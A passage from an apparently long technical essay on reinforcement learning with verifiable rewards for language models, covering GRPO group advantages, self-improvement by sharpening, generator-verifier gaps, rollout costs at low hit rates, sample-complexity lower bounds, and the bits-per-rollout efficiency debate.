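Here $\bar s_+$ is the average direction in parameter space that makes the correct rollouts more likely, and $\bar s_-$ is the same for the wrong ones. The multiplier $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. For a group of eight:

| Correct rollouts | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Multiplier $\sigma$ |
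|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

If all eight rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The formula divides zero by zero, but software usually adds a tiny constant to the denominator.) The model learns nothing from that problem in that step. Penalising failures with a reward of −1 wouldn't help, because the mean would also be −1. Fine-tuning on accepted answers would have nothing to train on either. How often this happens depends on the hit rate and the size of the group.

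Training could lower the probability of all eight failed answers by comparing their rewards with a fixed baseline instead of the group's mean. But on a hard problem, most of that probability would move to other wrong answers, because almost everything else the model might write is also wrong.

Groups that all fail or all succeed also reduce the number of problems that contribute to each update. *DAPO* discards these groups and keeps sampling until mixed groups fill the batch. Adding this step to *DAPO*'s other changes raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 42% to 50%. The discarded problems still use up rollouts, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes, and the model still learns nothing from them.

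Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation, so the multiplier becomes $\sigma^2$. A group with one success in eight then counts 44% as much as an evenly split group, compared with 66% in ordinary GRPO. In a simulation of 6,000 very simple problems, Bay and Yearick found that ordinary GRPO improved the hardest ones, while the version without the division stalled on them.

*DeepSeekMath* compared imitation (fine-tuning on correct answers) with GRPO on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Imitation worked better when the current model wrote the answers than when they all came from the starting model, though this advantage appeared only late in training, once the two models had become less alike. GRPO did better still, but it also used a trained reward model to grade the answers, so its advantage may not come only from learning from failures.

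### What one round guarantees

All of these methods try to move the model towards a filtered or reweighted version of itself, and Song and colleagues use this to bound the improvement from one round. The measured gap is $J(f_{\text{filtered}}) - J(f_{\text{old}})$, where $J$ is average quality, as before. Suppose the trained model's quality is within $\epsilon$ of the filtered answers' quality:

$$J(f_{\text{new}}) \ge J(f_{\text{filtered}}) - \epsilon.$$

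Subtracting $J(f_{\text{old}})$ from both sides gives

$$J(f_{\text{new}}) - J(f_{\text{old}}) \ge \text{gap} - \epsilon.$$

The improvement is therefore at least the measured gap minus the update's error. In the babysitting example, where filtering raised accuracy by 6.7 points, a model that falls two points short of the filtered answers would gain 4.7 points.

The bound guarantees almost no improvement on very hard problems. If the verifier is exact and one answer in 10,000 is correct, the gap is 99.99 percentage points, because filtering an unlimited supply of answers would leave only correct ones. But a batch of 128 rollouts will usually contain no correct answer to imitate, so the update error is almost as large as the gap.

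The gap and the update error must also be measured on the same set of problems, because a model that memorises the accepted answers has almost no update error on its training problems but may have a very large one on new problems.

### What carries over to other problems

The KL divergence also shows how far perfect filtering moves the model on a single problem. Every correct rollout becomes $1/p$ times as likely, so the logarithm in the definition is $\log(1/p)$ for every text the new model can write, and

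$$\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{new}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}}) = \sum_{y \text{ correct}} \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}{p}\,\log\frac{1}{p} = \log\frac{1}{p}.$$

Using natural logarithms, this is 1.4 at a hit rate of 25% and 9.2 at a hit rate of 0.01%. Correct answers are 2,500 times rarer on the second problem, but the change needed to solve it reliably is less than seven times as large.

A limit on how far an update can move the model therefore affects rare answers most. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) proves that, under a fixed KL limit, the probability of a correct action can rise from a very small $\delta$ only to the order of $1/\log(1/\delta)$. With a KL limit of 1, a hit rate of 25% could rise to 91%, but one of 0.01% could rise only to about 16%.

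Raising a model's hit rate on training problems is useful only if it helps with other problems, because the answer key already contains the training answers. A model could reach a 100% hit rate on 17 × 24 by memorising "408" or by getting better at carrying. Both might produce the same $\log(1/p)$ on that problem, but only better carrying would help with 23 × 19.

There is good evidence that some of the gain carries over. *DeepSeekMath* used reinforcement learning only on questions from GSM8K and MATH, and the model improved on every other benchmark in the evaluation, including Chinese ones. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) offers a more controlled test with knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out which.

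Training Gemma 3 4B, a small open Google model, with exact verdicts on puzzles with two or three people raised its accuracy on puzzles of that size from 62.0% to 78.4%. Accuracy also rose on larger puzzles, from 31.0% to 52.6% with four or five people and from 10.3% to 21.4% with six to eight. Memorised answers couldn't have helped with the larger puzzles, though learning the expected answer format might account for part of the gain.

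### Where new information comes from

An outside verifier adds new information through its checks. An answer key shows that 17 × 24 is 408, not 398, even if the model produces 398 more often. If the verifier is another language model, the information comes from what that model learned in training.

Measured generator-verifier gaps show that a model can sometimes improve by judging its own answers, even though it has no outside source of information. The same parameters produce both the answers and the verdicts, and the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, implies that further processing can't add information.

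Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain this as "sharpening", in which training on self-judged answers lets a model use less computation to reach knowledge it already has. Suppose a model starts a problem with algebra 60% of the time and then ends in one of three equally likely ways, so each algebra solution has a probability of 20%. The other 40% of the time it starts with a diagram, and nine times out of ten it then continues to one particular solution, which has a probability of 36%. That diagram solution is the model's most likely complete answer, but always taking the most likely next step leads to an algebra solution instead.

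Sharpening moves a model towards the answers it scores highest, whether the score is a probability, a vote or a written judgement. When the score is a probability, computing it for a given answer is easy, but finding the most likely answer is NP-hard in the worst case, which is itself a gap between generating and verifying.

Huang and colleagues analyse the case in which the score is the log-probability of the whole answer. One of their algorithms samples many answers, keeps the most likely one and fine-tunes on it. Another uses the log-probability as the reward in the penalised objective, for which the best policy is

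$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{\log \pi_{\text{old}}(y)/\beta} = \pi_{\text{old}}(y)^{1+1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, training squares every probability and rescales the results. This helps only if the most likely answer is right. Suppose the model's answers to 17 × 24 follow the proportions in the earlier group of eight, and treat each final answer as one response. Then 398 has a probability of 37.5%, the correct answer, 408, has 25%, and three other numbers have 12.5% each. Squaring raises 398 to 56% and leaves 408 at 25%. Cubing raises 398 to 71% and lowers 408 to 21%. Training with an answer key would instead have made 408 more likely than 398.

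Sharpening also depends on how often the model produces the answer it is being sharpened towards. Huang and colleagues define a coverage coefficient $C$ as the average, over problems, of one divided by the probability of the most likely answer. They prove that any method that only samples answers and looks up their probabilities needs, in the worst case, a number of samples roughly proportional to $C$. Fine-tuning on the best samples comes close to this limit. A method that seeks out unfamiliar answers can avoid the dependence on $C$, but the proof requires extra assumptions about the model's structure.

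For every combination of model and task in their experiments, choosing the most likely of 50 answers was more accurate than sampling one answer. Most of the benefit came from the first 10 or 20 samples. In some cases more samples made the results worse, partly because short answers tend to have higher probabilities and leave less room for intermediate steps.

Training on the selected answers preserved some of this benefit. Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy improved by a relative 19% on MATH, 12% on a set of logic questions and 2% on GSM8K, compared with taking the most likely token at each step. These figures are probably optimistic, since Huang and colleagues chose promising combinations to train and reported the best checkpoint from each run. The models could also usually find a correct answer within 50 attempts, so the experiments don't show how sharpening affects performance on problems the models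 very rarely solve.

### How repeated rounds end

If judging its own answers only helps a model use what it already knows, repeating the process should eventually stop helping. Song and colleagues tested this by having Qwen-1.5 models judge their own answers to GSM8K problems, fine-tuning each model on the answers it accepted, and repeating. The measured gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. With multiple-choice judging, the gap was close to zero after one round.

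The training also narrowed the range of answers. Pass@k rose from round to round for small values of $k$ but fell for large ones. The models had become more reliable on problems they often solved and less likely to solve the others even once in many attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to recognise rare correct answers, so training eliminated those answers and the models converged on wrong ones.

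Average accuracy can hide this loss. Suppose a model has a hit rate of 60% on one problem and 2% on another, and training changes these to 90% and 0.1%. Average accuracy rises from 31% to 45%. But the chance of solving the second problem within 128 attempts falls from 92% to 12%, so average pass@128 falls from 96% to 56%. The next round would also yield far fewer correct answers to the second problem, even with a perfect verifier.

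Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe how the gains level off with a pair of equations. They measure the solver by $U_s$, the average negative log-probability of the model's ordinary answers, and the verifier by $U_v$, the same quantity for answers that the model selects from several attempts. Lower values mean greater confidence. The gap is $G = U_s - U_v$, and they assume that it drives both kinds of improvement:

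$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -a\,k(G-G_\infty), \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -c\,k(G-G_\infty).$$

The solver improves faster than the verifier ($a > c$), so the gap closes and the improvement slows down. Subtracting the second equation from the first and solving gives

$$G(t) = G_\infty + (G_0 - G_\infty)\,e^{-k(a-c)t}.$$

The gap approaches a limit $G_\infty$, which need not be zero, so a model can stop improving while it is still better at checking answers than at producing them.

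Exponential curves fit Phi-4-mini's results over ten rounds well, with $R^2$ above 0.9. This supports the theory only moderately, because many processes that level off would fit such curves, and the equations are assumed rather than derived from how networks learn. Ability is also measured by the model's confidence, which can increase while the model converges on wrong answers. In these runs, though, accuracy on the MATH training problems did rise, from 30% to 45%.

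Sun and colleagues also replaced some of the self-selected answers with answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3. On MATH, this added 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 for Llama-3.2-3B beyond self-improvement alone. It made almost no difference on GSM8K, where the small models reached about 89% by themselves and DeepSeek-V3 scored 91%. The timing of the outside answers mattered less than how much better the stronger model was at the task. Supplying them early, late or evenly throughout training changed the results by about two points at most.

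Qi and colleagues compared self-judging with exact verdicts. Gemma 3 4B judged each of its own solutions several times and was then trained on pairs of confidently accepted and confidently rejected solutions. Across puzzles of all sizes, accuracy rose from 31.0% to 40.7% after one round, 43.3% after two and 44.1% after three. The third-round result came from the best of four acceptance thresholds, and the other three gave lower accuracy than the second round had. One round with exact verdicts raised accuracy from the same starting point to 46.6%. When exact verdicts replaced self-judging in the third round, accuracy reached 52.6%, so the model could still learn much more from these puzzles.

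Self-judging raised pass@1 but left pass@32 largely unchanged, as expected if training mainly makes existing solutions more likely. Self-judging was also less useful on open-ended mathematics and science questions. After training on 20,000 of them, the same model gained 1.6 points on a MATH test set and did not improve on GSM8K.

Larger models may learn more from their own judgements. Qi and colleagues had models revise rejected solutions using their own feedback, then trained each model to prefer the revisions it accepted over the attempts they replaced. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model rose from 47.5% to 52.8%, almost matching the 53.6% it reached with exact verdicts and no revision. The 1-billion-parameter model stayed at 7.8%, partly because its feedback often led it to change correct solutions into wrong ones.

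With exact verdicts, a loop can keep going for much longer, as it did for R1-Zero, but a small set of problems can still lead to overfitting, as probably happened with ReST-EM.

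## Estimating the cost of training at a low hit rate

On a hard problem, most of the money goes to rollouts that fail, so any estimate of the cost starts from the hit rate $p$. A correct answer takes $1/p$ rollouts on average, but the actual number varies widely. At a hit rate of one in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 rollouts will include no correct answer.

The chance that $n$ independent rollouts all fail is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the number of rollouts that has a 95% chance of including at least one success:

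$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p},$$

or about 30,000 in this case. Solving the same equation for $p$ gives the earlier upper limit of about $3/n$ after $n$ failures. A team that has seen 10,000 failures therefore can't rule out a hit rate of 0.0003, at which the next success would take about 3,300 more rollouts on average. It can't rule out zero either, at which no success would ever come.

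GRPO learns from a group only if some of its rollouts are correct and others are wrong. All $G$ rollouts fail with probability $(1-p)^G$ and all succeed with probability $p^G$, so the chance of a mixed group is

$$1-(1-p)^G-p^G.$$

For groups of 16, the formulas give:

| Hit rate | Rollouts per correct answer | Rollouts for a 95% chance of one | Groups that are mixed | Rollouts per mixed group |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
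| 0.1 | 10 | 29 | 81% | 20 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 299 | 15% | 108 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 2,995 | 1.6% | 1,008 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 29,956 | 0.16% | 10,008 |

Larger groups don't reduce the number of rollouts needed to get a mixed group. At a hit rate of 0.001, going from 8 to 64 rollouts per group raises the share of mixed groups from 0.8% to 6.2%, but each group takes eight times as many rollouts, so the average stays at a little over 1,000 rollouts per mixed group. With groups of 1,024, the average rises to about 1,600 because many groups then contain more than one success.

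### The price of one correct answer

If a rollout is 20,000 tokens long and the hit rate is 0.0001, getting one correct answer takes about 200 million generated tokens on average. Generating about 600 million tokens gives a 95% chance of at least one correct answer. At $d$ dollars per million tokens, the average cost of a correct answer is $200d$ dollars.

At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, one correct answer would cost $200, and ten correct answers to each of 1,000 such problems would cost $2 million. On a problem with a hit rate of 25%, a correct answer of the same length would cost $0.08.

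These figures assume that the hit rate stays the same, but successful training raises it. Suppose that every ten correct rollouts double the hit rate. The first doubling, from 0.0001 to 0.0002, takes about 100,000 rollouts, the second takes 50,000, and the third 25,000. Reaching a hit rate of about 0.4 takes twelve doublings and nearly 200,000 rollouts, half of them for the first doubling. Real training won't follow such a regular pattern, but the early successes will still take the most rollouts.

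### Checking, updating and waiting

The verifier has to check the failed rollouts too. If a test suite runs for ten seconds on one processor core, checking 10,000 rollouts takes about 28 core-hours for each correct answer. A language-model judge that reads each 20,000-token rollout and writes a 2,000-token assessment would generate another 20 million tokens per correct answer and read 200 million. Using an answer key avoids nearly all of this computation.

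Updating the model also takes compute, and its share of the total varies between tasks. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, estimates that its reinforcement learning used about five times as much compute for generating rollouts as for training on them. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained models to call software tools and found that updates took three to five times as much compute as generation. Generation probably took a smaller share there because a tool call is much shorter than a long chain of reasoning.

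At very low hit rates, generation should account for most of the compute in both settings, because a team can drop groups with no signal before the update. Suppose updating on a rollout takes four times as much compute as generating it. At a hit rate of 0.0001, about 10,000 rollouts yield one mixed group of 16. Updating on that group takes as much compute as generating 64 rollouts, which adds less than 1% to the total.

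Dropping the other groups isn't quite the same as keeping them. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that a group with zero advantage still changes the model if the objective includes a KL penalty. But that change only pulls the model back towards the reference model and carries no information about the answer.

Rollouts also take time, because a model generates its tokens one after another. At 50 tokens per second, a 20,000-token rollout takes almost seven minutes. Extra chips allow more rollouts to run at once but do little to speed up each one. With 1,000 running at a time, 10,000 rollouts take ten waves, or a little over an hour.

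The wait is longer if each wave has to finish before the next one starts. A few rollouts usually run much longer than the rest, and chips that have finished their own rollouts sit idle in the meantime. If the longest rollout in each wave has 32,000 tokens, the same ten waves take nearly two hours. The idle share is one minus the average length divided by the longest length. In *Olmo 3*, the average was 14,628 tokens and the maximum about 32,000, so this way of working would have wasted up to

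$$1-\frac{14{,}628}{32{,}000} \approx 54\%$$

of the compute. The Olmo team avoided most of this by starting a new rollout whenever an old one finished. Even so, the part of the system that updates the model spent 75% of its time waiting for data.

Idle chips can also sample extra groups to replace those with no signal. *DAPO* argues that this need not slow training much when everything has to wait for the longest rollouts anyway. This works while the number of extra groups is modest. *Olmo 3* describes an earlier approach that sampled three times as many problems as a batch needed, to be reasonably sure of filling it with mixed groups. With groups of 16, filling a batch would mean sampling nearly seven times as many groups as it holds at a hit rate of 0.01, and about 625 times as many at 0.0001.

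### Where a mixed budget goes

Training sets usually contain problems of very different difficulty. A set might have 1,000 problems at each of three hit rates, 0.5, 0.05 and 0.0005, with one group of 16 rollouts per problem. The problems at each hit rate would then use 320 million tokens, a third of the budget.

The number of mixed groups slightly overstates what the hardest problems contribute, because a group of 16 with a single success pushes the model only about half as hard as an evenly split one. The last column of this table, which adds up the sizes of all the advantages, takes that into account:

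| Hit rate | Correct rollouts | Mixed groups | Tokens per mixed group | Share of total advantage |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 8,000 | 1,000 | 0.32 million | 75.5% |
| 0.05 | 800 | 560 | 0.57 million | 24.2% |
| 0.0005 | 8 | 8 | 40 million | 0.3% |

The hardest problems use a third of the tokens but supply 0.3% of the training signal. About 48% of all tokens go to groups with no signal, and more than two-thirds of those tokens go to the hardest problems.

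A team could instead sample enough rollouts to expect ten correct ones on each problem. One problem of each kind would then need 20, 200 and 20,000 rollouts, so the hardest would take 99% of the rollouts. An equal split avoids this imbalance but teaches the model almost nothing about the hardest problems.

### Groups with no signal in published runs

In practice, often about half of all groups give no signal. In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, Koyluoglu (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answer 37,970 mathematics problems eight times each before training. The eight answers were either all correct or all wrong on 51.4% of the problems.

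The share of groups that give no signal stays high once training starts. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) reports averages over the first 200 training steps for three Qwen3 base models, with 256 problems per step and a group of eight rollouts for each problem. About 66% of groups gave no signal for the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and 51–56% gave none for the two larger ones. In nearly all of the smallest model's no-signal groups, every rollout failed. As model size increased, a larger share of the no-signal groups came from problems the model solved in every rollout.

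Training on tasks with many steps can be more erratic. *Selective Rollout* (2026) trained an agent on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a simulated text environment. On average, 42% of groups gave no signal, but the share in a single iteration ranged from about 10% to 90%. Groups in which every attempt failed were more common early in training.

Tool-calling runs wasted even more. Liu, Qian and colleagues filtered their data beforehand, but only about 20% of prompts gave a useful signal. Many of the other prompts had become too easy. Once the model succeeded in every rollout on a prompt, it did so again on the next pass through the data more than 80% of the time for single-turn tasks and more than 90% of the time for multi-turn conversations. *DAPO* found that the number of usable problems in a batch kept falling for the same reason.

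These shares depend heavily on which problems a team keeps. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on Nvidia's reasoning models, about 90% of training samples gave a useful signal because the team removed most of the problems that the model always or never solved after each pass.

A model's average accuracy predicts these shares as poorly as it predicted pass@k. With an average hit rate of 50% and groups of eight, the formula predicts that fewer than 1% of groups will give no signal. But if half the problems have a hit rate of 99% and the other half 1%, the average is still 50%, and 92% of groups give no signal. For this reason, *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* uses the prediction only as a reference point for the observed share.

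It is also hard to tell from the published shares how difficult the failed problems were. A model fails eight times in a row 17% of the time on a problem with a 20% hit rate, and every time on a problem far beyond its ability. After eight failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the hit rate is 31%. (The $3/n$ approximation to this bound is accurate only for larger $n$.) The number of further rollouts needed to get a signal from these problems could therefore range from one to more than a million.

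### Why cleverer sampling doesn't remove the cost

*Verification with Transfer* (Yueksel, 2026) shows that remembering failures and never repeating one can do little to save rollouts when the learner has no other information. Suppose the answer is a string of $k$ bits, all $2^k$ strings are equally likely at first, and the verifier accepts or rejects only complete answers. The learner then needs $2^k-1$ checks in the worst case to be certain of the answer, or 1,048,575 for a 20-bit answer.

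To see why, imagine that the verifier rejects everything. The replies are then always the same, so the learner's choices depend only on its own plan and any random numbers it uses. After $n$ checks it has tried at most $n$ answers, and it can name one more as a final guess. Its chance of success is therefore at most

$$\frac{n+1}{2^k},$$

which reaches 1 only when $n = 2^k-1$. A learner that never repeats an answer needs about half of $2^k$ checks on average, while one that guesses at random needs $2^k$. Perfect memory therefore only halves the average cost, and each extra bit in the answer doubles it again.

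Yueksel published the result in October 2026 with a proof in Lean. It assumes an exact verifier and a finite set of possible answers, exactly one of which is correct. It also assumes that there is no clue beforehand about which answer is right, and that the search gets no help from hints or related problems. The Lean proof shows that the conclusion follows from these assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe a language model.

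A trained model usually assigns higher probabilities to some answers than to others. In that case, the chance of success within $n$ checks is at most the combined probability of the $n+1$ most likely answers. In the 17 × 24 example, the model gives 398 a probability of 37.5% and 408 a probability of 25%. If those probabilities were accurate, one check followed by a final guess would succeed at most 62.5% of the time.

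Yueksel's bound concerns the search for a single answer, whereas training also changes the model that proposes the answers. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a limit that allows for such changes. Their coverage coefficient compares the best policy $\pi^*$ with the starting model $\pi_{\text{old}}$:

$$C = \max_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)},$$

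where $x$ is a problem and $y$ a response. If each problem has one correct response and the best policy always gives it, $C$ is $1/p$ on the hardest problem.

In the worst case, a learner must either submit at least an eighth of all possible responses to the verifier or generate a number of samples proportional to $C$, up to a cap. The cap grows exponentially with the number of parameters and with $1/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. For language models, an eighth of all possible responses is far too many to check, so the learner has to generate the samples.

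In the proof, one good response is hidden among many poor ones. The learner may adjust the model before sampling from it, but the good response remains very unlikely unless the adjustment already points almost exactly towards it. The learner can either try a vast number of adjustments or draw about $C$ responses from the starting model to find the good one.

This result also has strong assumptions. Training adjusts only a linear score for each response, the model must be able to represent the best policy, and the learner gets information about responses only by sampling them. The bound is also for the worst case, and a real problem may have structure that makes the search easier.

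The limit applies to generating responses, and checking them can take much less work. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm whose number of checks doesn't grow with $C$. This works because the rewards in their setting vary in a regular way with the features of a response, so the score of a poor response helps predict the score of a better one. That could save a lot of money if each check were a laboratory experiment, but the model would still have to generate as many responses.

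A right-or-wrong verdict on an answer doesn't allow the same saving. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) proves that, in the worst case, the number of checks itself must grow in proportion to one over the starting model's hit rate. This result is also for a model that is linear in fixed features. It assumes that each problem has one correct response, and that some setting of the parameters scores each correct token above the alternatives by a clear margin.

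The hit rate that determines the cost in this result depends on how many failures the team can accept. Suppose a team wants an error rate of 5%. If the problems are ranked from hardest to easiest by the starting model's hit rate, the cost depends on the hit rate 5% of the way through the ranking. The bound is proportional to the inverse of that hit rate, which is 100 if the model solves the problem once in 100 attempts. If the team wants an error rate of 1% and the hit rate 1% of the way through is one in a million, the inverse is a million.

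Choosing problems according to the model's current performance can reduce the number of rollouts needed after the start-up phase. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with a perfect verifier, this can lower the total from roughly $C/\varepsilon$ to $C + 1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the target error rate. (Both figures leave out logarithms and a factor for the complexity of the model.) With $C = 10{,}000$ and a target of 1%, the total falls from a million rollouts to 10,100, of which 10,000 are for start-up.

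To avoid that slow start, the learner needs information besides verdicts on complete answers, such as verdicts on individual steps. Suppose a solution has 13 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. On average, only one in $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ complete attempts succeeds. If a verifier can confirm each step before the model moves on, the model needs only about two tries per step, or 26 single-step tries in total.

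*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) describes this difference in terms of coverage. The coverage coefficient can be as low as 2 for single steps when it is $2^H$ for whole responses, where $H$ is the number of steps. But the full saving depends on accurate verdicts about unfinished work, which are often hard to get. The paper shows that if a learned verifier slightly overrates some steps, a method that relies on it at every step can drift far from the intended answers over a long solution.

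## Does one bit per attempt make the method too inefficient?

A right-or-wrong verdict on a whole rollout carries at most one bit of information, whereas in pretraining the model learns something from every token. Some writers argue that this difference makes reinforcement learning a very wasteful way to train a language model, and that its gains will soon require too much compute to continue. Others point to how quickly it improves models in practice.

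### Bits per token

The best-known version of the argument is Toby Ord's, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). It has three steps:

1. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Knowing how common each token is reduces this to about 11. Late in pretraining, a model predicts text so well that seeing the actual next token adds only about 3 bits.
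2. A right-or-wrong outcome adds at most one bit, however long the rollout is. That comes to 0.0001 bits per token for a rollout of 10,000 tokens, and a millionth of a bit per token for a long software task that takes a million.
3. Producing and learning from a token takes roughly the same compute in both kinds of training. Reinforcement learning therefore gives the model far less information per unit of compute.

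Dividing 3 bits by these figures gives ratios of 30,000 and 3 million. Ord's own range is 1,000 to 1,000,000, and the lower end would correspond to rollouts of about 330 tokens. The third step slightly overstates reinforcement learning's efficiency, because chips generate new text less efficiently than they process existing text.

To check the first step, Ord estimates that GPT-4 has about $10^{12}$ parameters, which can store about $3 \times 10^{13}$ bits, and was trained on about $10^{13}$ tokens. This leaves room for 3 bits per token. The match shows only that a model could store that much.

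Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less in either kind of training. A score for partial success could carry more than one bit. Some information is also more valuable, since whether an attempt succeeded always matters to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty internet comment rarely matters. His best guess is that the shortage of information limits the range of things a model learns, rather than how well it learns them. For example, DeepMind's early game-playing programs became superhuman at the games they trained on, but one that had mastered Go couldn't play noughts and crosses.

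### What a verdict is worth at a low hit rate

A verdict carries a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. A success that happens with probability $p$ is worth $-\log_2 p$ bits, and a failure is worth $-\log_2(1-p)$. Weighting each by how often it happens gives the average information in a verdict:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Someone who is simply shown the correct answer, which they would have given with probability $p$, gains $-\log_2 p$ bits every time.

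| Hit rate | Bits from a verdict | Bits from being shown the answer | Ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 3.3 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 6.6 | 82 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0015 | 13.3 | 9,000 |

A verdict carries more information than the answer when the hit rate is above 50%. On hard problems, where the hit rate is lower, the verdict carries less, and this loss adds to the one Ord describes. For example, a 10,000-token rollout at a hit rate of 0.0001 yields about 0.00000015 bits per token.

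However, this is largely the inefficiency of rare successes, measured in bits instead of rollouts. At a hit rate of 0.0001, a success takes 10,000 rollouts on average, and 10,000 verdicts carry 14.7 bits in total, slightly more than the 13.3 bits from being shown the answer. An estimate that already includes $1/p$ rollouts per success would count the same inefficiency twice if it also added a penalty for the small value of $H(p)$.

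People who make this argument often plot $H(p)$ with the hit rate on a logarithmic axis, which makes the range where verdicts are informative look like a thin slice at the end of training. They justify the axis by saying that, according to the power laws of pretraining, every tenfold rise in the hit rate takes the same amount of compute. But a power law implies that each tenfold rise multiplies the total compute needed by the same factor. If the hit rate grew in proportion to compute, going from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000 might take 9 units of compute, the next tenfold rise 90, and the one after that 900, so most of the compute would go to the higher hit rates.

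In reinforcement learning, early tenfold rises in the hit rate may take longer than later ones. Rad and colleagues derived an equation for the speed of learning. With an exact verifier, it implies that a small hit rate $p$ grows at a rate proportional to $p^{1.5}$. Going from 0.0001 to 0.001 would then take about three times as many steps as going from 0.001 to 0.01. So the logarithmic axis doesn't show how a run divides its compute, which also depends on which problems the team chooses and how good the model already is at them.

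Low hit rates also make training noisier. Each of R1-Zero's training steps had 512 rollouts. If every problem had a hit rate of 50%, a step would contain about 256 successes, give or take 11. At a hit rate of 0.001, 60% of steps would contain no success at all, and most of the others would contain one. A single success in a group of 16 has an advantage of 3.9, compared with 1 for each success in an evenly split group. Most steps would therefore give the model no guidance, and the rest would usually push it strongly towards whatever one rollout happened to do.

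In pretraining, by contrast, the noise is worst near the end, when most of the model's remaining errors are on things it could never predict, such as a stranger's favourite colour.

### Why a few bits can be enough

A model can improve quickly from few bits of feedback. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* counts 5.3 million rollouts in the training of R1-Zero, so the verdicts carried at most 5.3 million bits. That is less data than many photographs take up, but it was enough for the model's large gains on the AIME. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the compute for that run at 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute.

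One explanation is that these few bits all concern the task. Pretraining supplies far more information, but most of it is about other things. A model trained on a written solution to 17 × 24 learns how to multiply, but it also learns to predict whether the writer put "so the answer is" or "which gives". The adjustments for wording don't help it get the right answer, and they can outweigh the ones that do. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model based only on whether it succeeded.

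The same account explains why the gains can be sudden. In pretraining, cutting the learning rate after a long run often produces a rapid improvement, because smaller steps average out noise that had kept the model from learning finer details. Reinforcement learning may have a similar effect, but concentrated on a few tasks. This theory is speculative, but researchers have tested parts of it.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) makes this argument more precise. If a model writes $k$ rollouts on a problem, the verdicts carry at most $k$ bits. Features of the rollouts that have nothing to do with success, such as the choice of wording, are about as common in failures as in successes, so their effects cancel out over many rollouts. A model trained on a written solution has no failures to compare it with, so it has to treat every token as equally important.

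If so, reinforcement learning should need only a very small change to the model. Morris and colleagues tested this by freezing Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and training just 13 added numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Training them with GRPO raised accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, while supervised training on worked solutions raised it only to 83%. With 120 added numbers, GRPO reached 95% and supervised training reached 84%.

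Part of this gain may come from learning the answer format, since the same untrained model scored 88% on GSM8K in another set-up. The results on harder problems are therefore more convincing. In that other set-up, training 13 numbers raised average accuracy across six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the improvement from training all 7.6 billion parameters. Llama models needed larger updates than Qwen models, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining.

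Thinking Machines Lab found the same pattern with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned mathematics as well with the smallest version of LoRA, which had about 3 million trainable parameters, as it did with full training. The verdicts in that run carried at most 320,000 bits, so even the smallest version had more than enough capacity to store them.

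Defenders of reinforcement learning also point out that it works better than repeatedly training a model on its own successful rollouts. Such training computes a loss at every token, so by a simple count of bits per token it should work much better than reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath*'s comparison of the two methods fits the defenders' claim, although its reinforcement learning method, GRPO, had the advantage of graded rewards.

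This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model wrote those tokens itself. They contain no outside information except that the verifier accepted them. If the current model $\pi$ writes the rollouts, and $p$ is its hit rate, the average update from imitating the correct ones is

$$\sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y) = \nabla p,$$

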